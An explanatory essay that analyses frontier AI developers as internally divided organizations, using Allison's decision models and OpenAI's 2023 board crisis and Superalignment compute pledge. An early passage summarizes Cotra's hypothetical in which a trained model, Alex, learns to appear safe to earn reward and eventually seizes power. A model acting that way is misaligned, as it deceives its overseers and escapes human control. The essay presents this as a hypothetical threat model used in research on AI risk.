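# Frontier AI companies as divided organizations: who decides, and what safety plans assume

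## The single-actor assumption and its alternatives

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Journalists, officials and safety researchers commonly speak of such a company as if it were one person who has consistent goals and chooses the best means to them. They say, for example, that OpenAI wants to stay ahead or that Anthropic worries about misuse. Political scientists, who have long argued over the same habit in writing about states, call it the unitary-actor assumption. A plainer name is the single-actor model.

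Treating a company as a single actor saves time and is often harmless. The assumption becomes doubtful when people inside the company want different things and the outcome depends on who prevails. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive and he returned within days, which is hard to explain as one person's plan.

The assumption matters most in plans for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. These plans cover when a developer should slow down, how much it should spend on safety research and when it should go to a government. Such advice works only if someone inside the company wants to follow it and has the power to.

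### Magma and the nearcast

Several of the published plans concern an imaginary company called Magma. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022) describes a scenario in which Magma trains a single model, Alex, by rewarding it for work that human judges like on a wide range of tasks. Alex becomes a capable planner, comes to understand its own training, and learns that looking safe earns reward. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on science and technology, human control loosens, and Alex seizes power.

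Cotra's argument assumes that companies race ahead without pausing short of dangerous capability, that the training method keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She thought the second assumption plausible. She did not believe the other two but adopted them as a baseline for judging better behavior, and she called the exact scenario very unlikely. She also listed other simplifications: a single giant training run, a clean border between laboratory and deployment, a world that earlier AI has not yet changed much, and a generalist model instead of a set of specialists. She did not list agreement inside Magma as a simplification, though she did notice disagreement at real companies. As far as she could tell, many researchers and executives did not expect a takeover even in her scenario, and she feared that some companies would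 race ahead unless researchers came closer to a common view.

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reused her hypothetical company, Magma, and asked what it should do. He called his method nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, in a world much like today's. In his scenario, Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. If they go ahead, their system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. If they hold back, a less careful competitor may build a misaligned system instead.

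Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. He wrote about one company, Magma, for simplicity, not because he expected only one to matter, and he assumed that it is a good actor, in effect as well as in intention. He also thought that leading companies might behave very differently from one another, for corporate and political reasons as much as technical ones. But internal divisions could undermine one of his assumptions, that Magma can hold back a system for somewhere between six months and two years for the sake of safety. His reasons are that Magma may have a large lead in money, algorithms or talent, or that its nearest competitors may be about as cautious as it is. Both concern Magma's position relative to competitors, not whether its investors, product managers and researchers would accept a two-year delay.

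Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher who later wrote a plan for the same imaginary company, went further and gave Magma a single objective, to minimize the risk of an AI takeover. This made his plan clearer, because with one objective a writer can work out which action is best and show the reasoning. A plan for a divided company would first have to deal with its internal disagreements. Readers can reasonably treat Magma as an ideal and ask separately how close any real company comes to it.

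Sceptics of the AI companies often keep the single-actor simplification but replace Magma with a company whose goal is profit. They argue that investors and suppliers of computing power have spent so much that they force every leading developer to maximize profit, so a company's structure and internal safety policies deserve little attention.

### The groups inside a developer

A real developer contains at least seven groups whose interests can diverge. A group can influence decisions through formal power, which comes from charters, contracts and votes, or through leverage, which comes from what it can threaten to withhold, such as labor, money or computing power.

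The founders and the chief executive decide what the company trains, when it releases models, how much computing power each team gets, and who leads the teams. They can also threaten to leave, which gives them a lot of influence if investors backed the company because of them. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest transactions, but it cannot train a model, and it learns most of what it knows about the company from the people it supervises. Investors supply money and cloud partners supply data centers, sometimes as part of the same deal, and their greatest leverage is the ability to withhold the next instalment.

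Among the staff, capability researchers, who make the models more powerful, have know-how that a competitor would pay for immediately. Product teams deal with customers and launch dates, and they bring customers' impatience into internal discussions. The safety team tests for dangerous capabilities and gives the company credibility. It can refuse to sign off if the company's safety framework (its published rules on which capabilities call for which precautions) requires its approval, and its members can resign publicly. Some employees in each team hold equity (shares or rights to shares), so their savings rise and fall with the company's valuation. A delay that a safety researcher asks for may therefore cost her money.

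Few people have stop authority, the power to halt training or release rather than only advise a halt. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) concluded from public sources that consequential decisions to go ahead or stop still rest with senior people: chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees, and the responsible scaling officers who oversee a company's safety framework. Beneath them, AI agents do a growing share of the work. By the companies' own figures, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, and OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. This should weaken the threat to withhold labor for most employees but may strengthen it for a few, since, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, the steps that people still perform become the bottleneck for everything else,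 and whoever performs one can hold up the company.

### Allison's three explanations

The best-known alternative to the single-actor model comes from the study of foreign policy. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, used the episode to show that analysts who ask why "the Soviet Union" did something are assuming that a country acts like a person. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) set out three ways of explaining the same decision, and Allison expanded them into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

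He illustrated them with a chess game in which an observer sees the moves on a screen but not the players. The observer would at first assume that one player is moving the pieces and trying to win. After several games, the observer might instead suspect a loose alliance of departments, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players with separate aims who share power over the pieces and bargain over each move. In that last case, Black might lose a knight with no gain to the side as a whole, while the black rook becomes the chief guardian of the palace.

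Suppose that Magma's safety team asks for a three-month delay before the release of a new model. If Magma is Allison's rational actor, it has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if Magma releases now, s the lower risk after three months of further work, and d the risk that a less careful competitor adds in the meantime. If Magma's only objective is Clymer's, it delays whenever r − s is greater than d. For example, it waits if r is 2%, s is 1% and d is 0.4%. If it also cares about revenue, it delays only if (r − s − d) × H is greater than C, where H is how bad it takes a catastrophe to be and C is the cost of the delay. Neither rule depends on who asks, so the request matters only as information about r and s. An outsider who learns that Magma refused will conclude that it thought the extra safety was small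 or the revenue large. Allison objected to this kind of inference, from an act to the goal that would make the act reasonable.

Allison's second explanation is that large organizations act through standing procedures, so what they do tomorrow will differ only slightly from what they do today. One of his examples is Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a formal war warning, word that Japan had changed its codes, and notice that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. Nobody chose to ignore the danger, but the Navy did that day what it had done on the two days before. An analyst who assumed honesty and competence would have predicted that the fleet had left the harbor.

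On this view, the fate of the safety team's request depends on whether the company already has a procedure for it. If the safety framework names the capability that worries the team and sets a test and a threshold for it, the delay may follow almost automatically, even if some people would like to ship. If the framework does not name the capability, no procedure applies and the launch stays on schedule. Allison observed that organizations prepare for standard scenarios they devise themselves. The U.S. Air Force's Tactical Air Command, for example, kept training for combat with enemy aircraft when it was more likely to be supporting ground troops in Vietnam. A safety framework is also a list of standard scenarios, so a company that relies on one would probably be unprepared for a danger the framework's writers did not foresee.

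Allison's third explanation is bargaining. Officials with different responsibilities and ambitions push for different things, and the result may be something none of them intended. It depends heavily on who asks for the delay, who is in the room, and what else is being negotiated that week. The likely outcome is a compromise, such as a delay of three weeks instead of three months, a release to selected customers first, or a launch on the planned day with a promise of more computing power for safety research. Outsiders would be wrong to read such a compromise as the company's considered judgment of the risk, because possibly nobody in the company holds that judgment.

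### The firm as a coalition, and the decision to leave

Allison borrowed much of his account of routine from research on business firms. James March had described the firm as a political coalition in 1962, and he and Richard Cyert built a theory on that idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their theory, a firm has no goal until its managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers bargain over the terms on which they take part. The goals that outsiders attribute to the firm are the terms of the current bargain, which include promises about policy as well as pay. This goes further than Allison's account of officials bargaining over a single decision, because the bargaining also determines the firm's purpose.

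Such bargains seldom remove a conflict. Allison borrowed their phrase "quasi-resolution of conflict" for what happens instead: members agree on limits that everyone can live with, but still disagree underneath. They avoid confronting the disagreement partly by attending to goals one at a time. The product team handles the launch and the safety team handles the safety report, and as long as the two are kept separate, nobody has to say which comes first. Vague promises also help, because committing to specifics would force the argument now. According to the introduction to an October 2025 interview with Cotra, AI companies say they will redirect resources to alignment and security when AI begins to speed up AI research, but none has committed to a specific fraction of its AI labor.

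A request for a delay forces the company to weigh the two goals against each other. On Cyert and March's account, the outcome should depend on slack, their name for resources beyond what the firm needs to keep its members from leaving. A company with plenty of money can grant the delay and compensate those who object. When money is short, or a competitor has just released something better, the delay deprives some members of the coalition of what they had counted on, and old promises are renegotiated. One would therefore expect safety commitments to hold when money is plentiful and to give way under financial or competitive pressure, even if no one's beliefs change.

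The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) provides terms for how those who lose such a renegotiation can respond. Members of a declining organization can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing things (voice). A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could credibly leave. But those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organization then loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Loyalty delays exit, which gives complaints time to have an effect.

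A safety team that asks for a delay is using what Hirschman called voice. If the company refuses, his scheme predicts further complaint, perhaps in public, then departures, which leave fewer people likely to ask next time. But an employee who would forfeit shares by leaving may stay for reasons other than loyalty. The most worried employees may also not be the ones who leave. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a formal model of civil servants under presidents who impose policies they dislike. In the model, moderates are the most likely to quit, while officials with more extreme views may stay in the hope of shaping policy under the next president. This result depends on power changing hands. A researcher at a company whose founder cannot be removed has less reason to wait, so Hirschman's prediction that the most worried leave first seems the better guess there.

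### What the critics leave standing

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that Allison had overlooked the person in charge: "The President chooses most of the important players and sets the rules." Presidents appoint department heads, choose whose advice to hear, and reassign budgets and tasks. During the missile crisis, Kennedy brought in his brother, whose office gave him no claim to be there, and vetoed his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft missile site after an American spy plane was lost. Krasner also denied that officials simply speak for their departments, noting that the secretary of defense favored a far more peaceful approach than the generals under him. He objected on moral grounds too, because if the bureaucracy decides, nobody is to blame and leaders have an excuse for their failures.

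The argument applies fairly well to an AI developer. A chief executive appoints the head of safety, decides to whom that person reports, and can dissolve the team. We would therefore expect the request for a delay to get whatever answer the chief executive already favored, and lasting disagreement to end in a dismissal. The moral point also applies, because an executive can avoid responsibility by saying that the organization is complicated, just as a president can.

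Krasner granted, though, that some options never reach the president and that departments go their own way when he isn't paying attention. A chief executive who is raising money, buying computing power and releasing models every few months presumably has little attention to spare. It is also easier to appoint a like-minded person than a like-minded department. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) models a legislature that hands authority to an agency whose members disagree among themselves, and finds that the legislature often does better to choose an agency that is not its ally, though this applies to companies only by analogy. A larger difference is that no board can dismiss a president, so Krasner's argument fits a founder who controls the votes much better than a chief executive whom directors can dismiss.

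Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, made a more technical criticism. They compared Allison's models by whether they assume one decision maker or many, shared or conflicting goals, perfect or imperfect rationality, and full or partial information. The routine and bargaining models, which Allison had presumably meant as alternatives, turned out to make much the same assumptions. They called the bargaining model an "analytical kitchen sink," with so many variables that it could hardly explain even the one crisis for which Allison designed it. The book was revised in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that some of the original's conceptual problems remained. These criticisms matter for applying Allison to AI companies, because a model that includes personality, position and accident will fit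 any dispute after the fact.

Bendor and Hammond thought that Allison had treated the rational actor model unfairly by assuming that the actor has all the information it needs. A single actor that is uncertain about its rivals' capabilities can have good reasons to change course. A developer that promises caution and hurries a few months later may be internally divided, or it may have learned something about a competitor, so erratic behavior alone does not refute the single-actor model.

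A loud argument does not show that people have different goals, since people who share a goal can disagree about how to reach it. Bendor and Hammond argued for separating conflicts of belief from conflicts of interest. People with different goals are likely to bargain, while those who differ only in their beliefs are likely to try persuading each other with evidence and turn to politics as a last resort. A safety team that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and a chief executive who puts it at 0.1% may dread it equally. Better tests could settle their dispute, but not a dispute with an investor who simply wants the revenue this quarter.

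Separate teams can make an organization more reliable than the people in it. If each of n independent teams finds a given flaw with probability p, at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With three teams that each have a 60% chance, that probability is about 94%. Bendor and Hammond drew their example from the Polaris missile program, where the Navy had several teams develop the same component. The formula holds only if the teams are independent, which is doubtful if all three rely on the same AI model to summarize their results. It also doesn't cover whether a team that finds a flaw has the authority to act on it.

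The most useful part of their critique is the question of why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. They found two good reasons in the older literature. A subordinate may have supporters outside the organization who can make trouble for the superior, or may know things that the superior does not. In a developer, a safety team can get outside support from regulators, journalists and rival employers, and knowledge from the tests it runs. That knowledge tends to give the team influence without the chief executive noticing, by shaping which problems he hears about and how they are described, because a superior who knows that he is ignorant can set about learning. Reporting lines also matter. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, the head of research weighs a delay for safety against the schedule, and the board may never hear of it.

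Formally, the board is the chief executive's superior and can dismiss him at any time. By Bendor and Hammond's reasoning, the board will still have to bargain with him if he has more support than it does among investors, cloud partners and employees who could leave, and if he knows the company better than its directors do.

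## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without bargaining with him. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who voted against him were leaving the board. Many of the people involved have since testified under oath, so we know far more about these five days than about most boardroom fights, though nearly every witness had something at stake.

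### A board that answered to no investor

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit stayed in control. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the governing body for all of its activities and said that the independent directors held no equity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and owned a minority stake in the subsidiary but had no seat on the board.

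Directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its mission, which in OpenAI's case is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. In May 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Elon Musk's side, at $1,500 an hour, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost because he had sued too late. Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer questioned what he knew about AI and the value of the company's technology, but the general rule is not controversial.

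The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three of the six directors in November 2023 had co-founded OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University center that studies technology and security. Three more directors had left earlier that year, so four critics of Altman, who would have been a minority on a board of nine, were enough to remove him.

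In sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam," and would not call this planning because removal was not feasible before then.

### Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that a starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever's decision to confide in the directors. After some conversations they asked him for evidence, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. On its first page he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just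 find a way to make them disappear." He also sent the board a memo criticizing Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had talked with her about removing Altman "for a long time," according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Some of what she passed on was hearsay. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He based this on Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Murati was also his source for the claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He did not check with Lightcap or Brockman, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. The memo named people the directors might want to interview,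 but Sutskever knew of no one who had interviewed them.

One item concerned safety directly. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought of sending GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not asked Kwon. He conceded in the deposition that he did not know whether the model went through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Other items were complaints about management. For instance, he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, which Amodei made before he left to found Anthropic. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright.

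This was little preparation for dismissing the head of a company then worth about $80 billion, and Sutskever partly agreed. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He said he had learned no facts that changed his view of Altman, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." Murati's own testimony makes the memo look stronger than its method would suggest. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that, in a recording played at the trial, she said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, was at times deceptive with her, and undermined her in her job. But she also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

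### Friday to Tuesday

Around noon Pacific time on Friday, the directors fired Altman on a video call, with a few minutes' warning. Half an hour later they announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," but gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman was supposed to stay on as president, but he quit that afternoon. That evening SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Pachocki resigned in support of Altman, although Sutskever's memo had named him as one of the people Altman set against Sutskever.

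Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no advance notice. He testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors afterwards, and he suspected jealousy. He called OpenAI "amateur city," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. McCauley said the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup."

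By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drafting papers for a new company to house Altman's group, according to internal documents shown in court. He told the jury he wanted to keep the staff from founding a rival or leaving for different employers. Investors, including Thrive Capital, were pressing for Altman's return. Thrive was about to lead a deal that would let OpenAI employees sell some of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt.

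Sutskever testified that on that Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's leaders would take over both companies. He did not know which side had proposed it. The directors then held a call with a group that included Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy with the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, but this rests on his memory alone.

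OpenAI's lawyer suggested in the deposition that Toner had been too close to Anthropic. She had once had ties to Open Philanthropy, as had Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for Anthropic. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her departure from the board with Altman, and at one point supported her leaving. Within a few weeks he had instead sided with her against Altman.

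On Sunday Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. According to press reports, Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were pushing for a new board. Murati, the directors' choice as interim chief executive and the main source of their evidence, was now trying to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, after others had reportedly turned the job down. Dozens of employees said they would resign. Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, which anyone who followed them could join.

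On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal. That evening Nadella said "surprises are bad" and demanded changes in how OpenAI was governed (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

The two sides reached terms on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him, former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor as chair and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft's influence on the choice of directors is documented in text messages in which Nadella, Altman and two other Microsoft executives discussed candidates.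 GeekWire reported that one of those executives, chief technology officer Kevin Scott, responded to the name of Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no." Nadella acknowledged vetoing some names and approving others. The outgoing board did formally appoint its successors, as Taylor pointed out, but by then it had little choice. Publicly, Nadella called the new board a first step toward "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance" (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023).

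### Whether safety was the reason

None of the witnesses disputes that the board had the legal right to act, or that OpenAI came close to losing most of its staff. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley wanted different things that week, but all four describe a chief executive whose colleagues could not rely on what he told them.

Altman disputes this. In May 2026 he testified that he had not tried to deceive the board, that he regretted what he called misunderstandings, and that he had felt "an incredible betrayal" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). He said he went back because he cared about the mission and the people, though he could have earned a lot of money and had an easier life at Microsoft. Asked on cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Altman Testifies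 About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*), but the jury did not have to decide who was right about his honesty.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board, with Taylor and Summers overseeing its work. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," and he rejoined the board. By the company's summary, trust between him and the old board had broken down, but worries about product safety were not behind the dismissal. This was the only inquiry that interviewed people on both sides, and Sutskever, whom the lawyers questioned, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. But the firm reported to directors whom Altman and Nadella had helped to choose, and according to *The New Yorker* it produced no written report, so outsiders have only the company's account. Even if Altman's conduct did not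 require dismissal, the board could still have been entitled to dismiss him. Schizer's standard, whether the chief executive is advancing the mission, leaves much more to the directors' judgment.

The evidence from that week suggests that the dismissal was not about the safety of any particular model. The announcement mentioned only candor, and Shear wrote on taking the job that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause," but a pattern of behavior concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

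Safety still explains why candor mattered so much to some directors. Toner said in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release without any communication to the board, though she now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. McCauley said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that she doubted the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Directors who stop believing the chief executive lose their only regular way of knowing whether a safety review took place. The directors seem to have dismissed Altman over trust, and at least Toner and McCauley seem to have cared about trust partly because of safety. No witness described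 Altman refusing a proposal to halt or delay a model.

Each of these accounts benefits the person who gave it to some degree. Sutskever runs a competing company and still owns a stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion when he testified, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Murati also has her own AI company. Their criticism of Altman fits their interests as competitors, but Sutskever's stake gives him a reason not to harm OpenAI.

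### Formal power against leverage

Only the four directors had any formal power to settle the matter, yet they had almost nothing they could withhold.

| Group | Formal power | Leverage | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four directors | A majority on the board | Very little | The nonprofit's control over the technology |
| Altman and Brockman | Two votes of six | Loyal staff, a place to go | Their posts; Altman said he had no direct equity |
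| Other executives | None | Daily running of the company | The company they ran |
| Employees | None | Their labor, all at once | Their jobs and the share sale |
| Microsoft | None | Money, computing power, jobs for the staff | Its investment and the technology behind its products |
| Thrive and other investors | None | Money for the share sale | The value of their stakes |

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not prevent him from leading OpenAI's staff elsewhere. The nonprofit they governed was barely an organization. Nadella said under cross-examination that he was not aware of it having any full-time employees before March 2026.

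The credibility of a threat to quit depends on the alternative job. Suppose that an employee's job and shares are worth V if OpenAI survives and nothing if it collapses, that p is the chance of collapse if the directors stay, and that a job at Microsoft is worth M. She does better to leave when M > (1 − p) × V. With invented values of 100 for V and 60 for M, she should stay as long as p is below 40%. But every colleague who signs the letter raises p. If fifty people sign, most of them might be bluffing, but once 745 have signed, almost nobody has a reason to stay behind. Microsoft's offer also strengthened the threat by raising M for everyone at once.

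Toner described the effect similarly. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), written for an affiliate of *The Epoch Times*, quoted her as saying that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his return. Nadella said he had made the offer because the employees were already planning to quit, which is compatible with Toner's account. He also had less to fear from a collapse of OpenAI than the directors did, since Microsoft would have kept its rights in the technology.

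Nobody can know how many of the 745 would have left, because signing a letter is much easier than resigning. The share sale gave them a financial reason to want the old arrangement back. Others doubtless thought, as Nadella did, that the board had behaved badly and refused to explain itself. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of the employees' power over the board, but weak evidence of their opinion of Altman.

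The offer also changed the directors' choice. In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told them that without Altman OpenAI would be destroyed, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, by Sutskever's account, that it would be consistent. Her reply follows from the legal position, though many people thought it reckless. A nonprofit exists for its mission, and closing an AI company could conceivably serve humanity better than keeping it open. Sutskever agreed that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but he was sure that OpenAI was not in them. Once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, however, destroying OpenAI would no longer have disbanded its research. It would have moved the same people and work to a company with an ordinary duty to its shareholders. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. A director who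 cared only about safety could now reasonably prefer that Altman work under a weakened nonprofit than under no nonprofit at all.

This makes Sutskever's change of sides less surprising. He and Toner both most wanted OpenAI to continue without Altman, but they differed on the alternatives. Sutskever seems to have preferred OpenAI with Altman to a merger or a collapse, while Toner, judging by her reported remarks, was willing to accept either of those. Their alliance could therefore last only while their first choice was possible. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. When Musk's lawyer suggested money as a motive, he answered that he had not been worried about his equity. His own lawyer would not let him say what it was worth in 2023. The stake was certainly large, and his testimony is the only evidence on whether it influenced him.

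The directors misjudged several people. Sutskever had not expected employees to cheer, but he "had not expected them to feel strongly either way." He then stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plans. The directors also mistook Murati's complaints about Altman for a wish to remove him. Senior executives who give a board evidence against their boss may want him reined in, and dismissal went much further. Murati later pressed the directors for a better justification, although much of their evidence had come from her. The directors may have withheld details partly to protect her, which would explain why their public reasons stayed so vague, but no one has confirmed this.

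Much of the trouble came from secrecy. The directors feared that Altman would defeat the plan if he heard of it, so they could not warn Microsoft, sound out the staff, interview the people named in the memo or give Altman a chance to answer. Secrecy made the vote possible but left them unprepared for Saturday. Altman had supporters outside the board's control and better knowledge of the company, which in Bendor and Hammond's terms are the two advantages that force a superior to bargain. The directors avoided bargaining before the vote but had to do it afterwards, from a weaker position.

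Any legal settlement still needed the votes of the directors who had dismissed Altman, and they used those votes to get an investigation, keep Altman and Brockman off the new board, and keep one of themselves on it. But the investigation cleared Altman, and he was a director again within four months. In a 2024 podcast interview that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, Altman acknowledged that the board's legal power to dismiss him had not quite worked in practice, and called this "its own kind of governance failure."

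### What Allison's models explain

If OpenAI is treated as a single rational actor, it dismissed its chief executive on Friday and wanted him back by Tuesday. That reversal could be rational. The directors learned over the weekend how many people would leave and where they could go, and a single decision maker who learned the same things might well have changed its mind. Toner's talk of a changed calculus fits this model almost perfectly. But it describes the board, which was only one of the parties, and much of the board's new information consisted of threats from the others, including mass resignation, which a single actor would not threaten against itself. The model also doesn't explain why Murati supplied the evidence and then opposed its use.

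Allison's account of organizational routine best explains the weeks before the vote. The board seems to have had no routine for checking on the chief executive, so the directors relied on one executive's screenshots, forwarded by another. They did have a procedure for removing a director, the written consent in the bylaws, and that step went smoothly. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is also about routine, since it concerns whether a standing review applied to that release. Allison's account explains little of what happened from Friday afternoon on. Microsoft had papers for a new company within a day, and nearly the whole staff signed a letter that no procedure at OpenAI provided for.

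The bargaining model explains the settlement best. Nobody had proposed on Friday that Altman return under investigation and without a board seat, with D'Angelo still on the board. Each term makes sense only as a concession one side won from the other. The model also explains how Sutskever could oppose Toner in October, join her in November and abandon her three days later without changing his opinion of Altman. But Allison wrote about officials, whose positions in government give them a place in the bargaining. Microsoft had no position in OpenAI, and neither did Altman by the time he negotiated. An analyst who used OpenAI's bylaws to list the players on 16 November would have found six people and missed Nadella and the 745 employees.

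## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the departures that followed

On 5 July 2023, four months before Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. Sutskever would lead it with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). The team would work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Sutskever signed, OpenAI made a public promise about how it would use its computing power. It also admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent system and gave itself four years to find one.

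The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align its more capable successors. Chips were therefore one of the main things the team needed from the rest of the company. OpenAI promised them in one sentence, saying it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

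### How much 20% was

The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI kept buying chips, it could keep the promise while giving the problem a smaller share of its computing power every year. Many readers thought the pledge covered a share of all OpenAI's computing power. The South China Morning Post applied the four-year period to acquiring the computing power instead of using it, and wrote of what OpenAI "has secured over the next four years." ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a page on a site that tracks companies' policies, paraphrases an OpenAI safety page as committing "20% of its computing resources," without the cutoff date or the four-year period.

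A person close to the team told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* that nobody had ever explained whether OpenAI meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. The table shows how much computing power the team would have received under each interpretation. It assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and that the amount doubled every year, to 800 in the fourth.

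| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all computing power as it grows | 20 | 160 | 300 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same fifth, nearly all in the last year | 1 | 17 | 20 |

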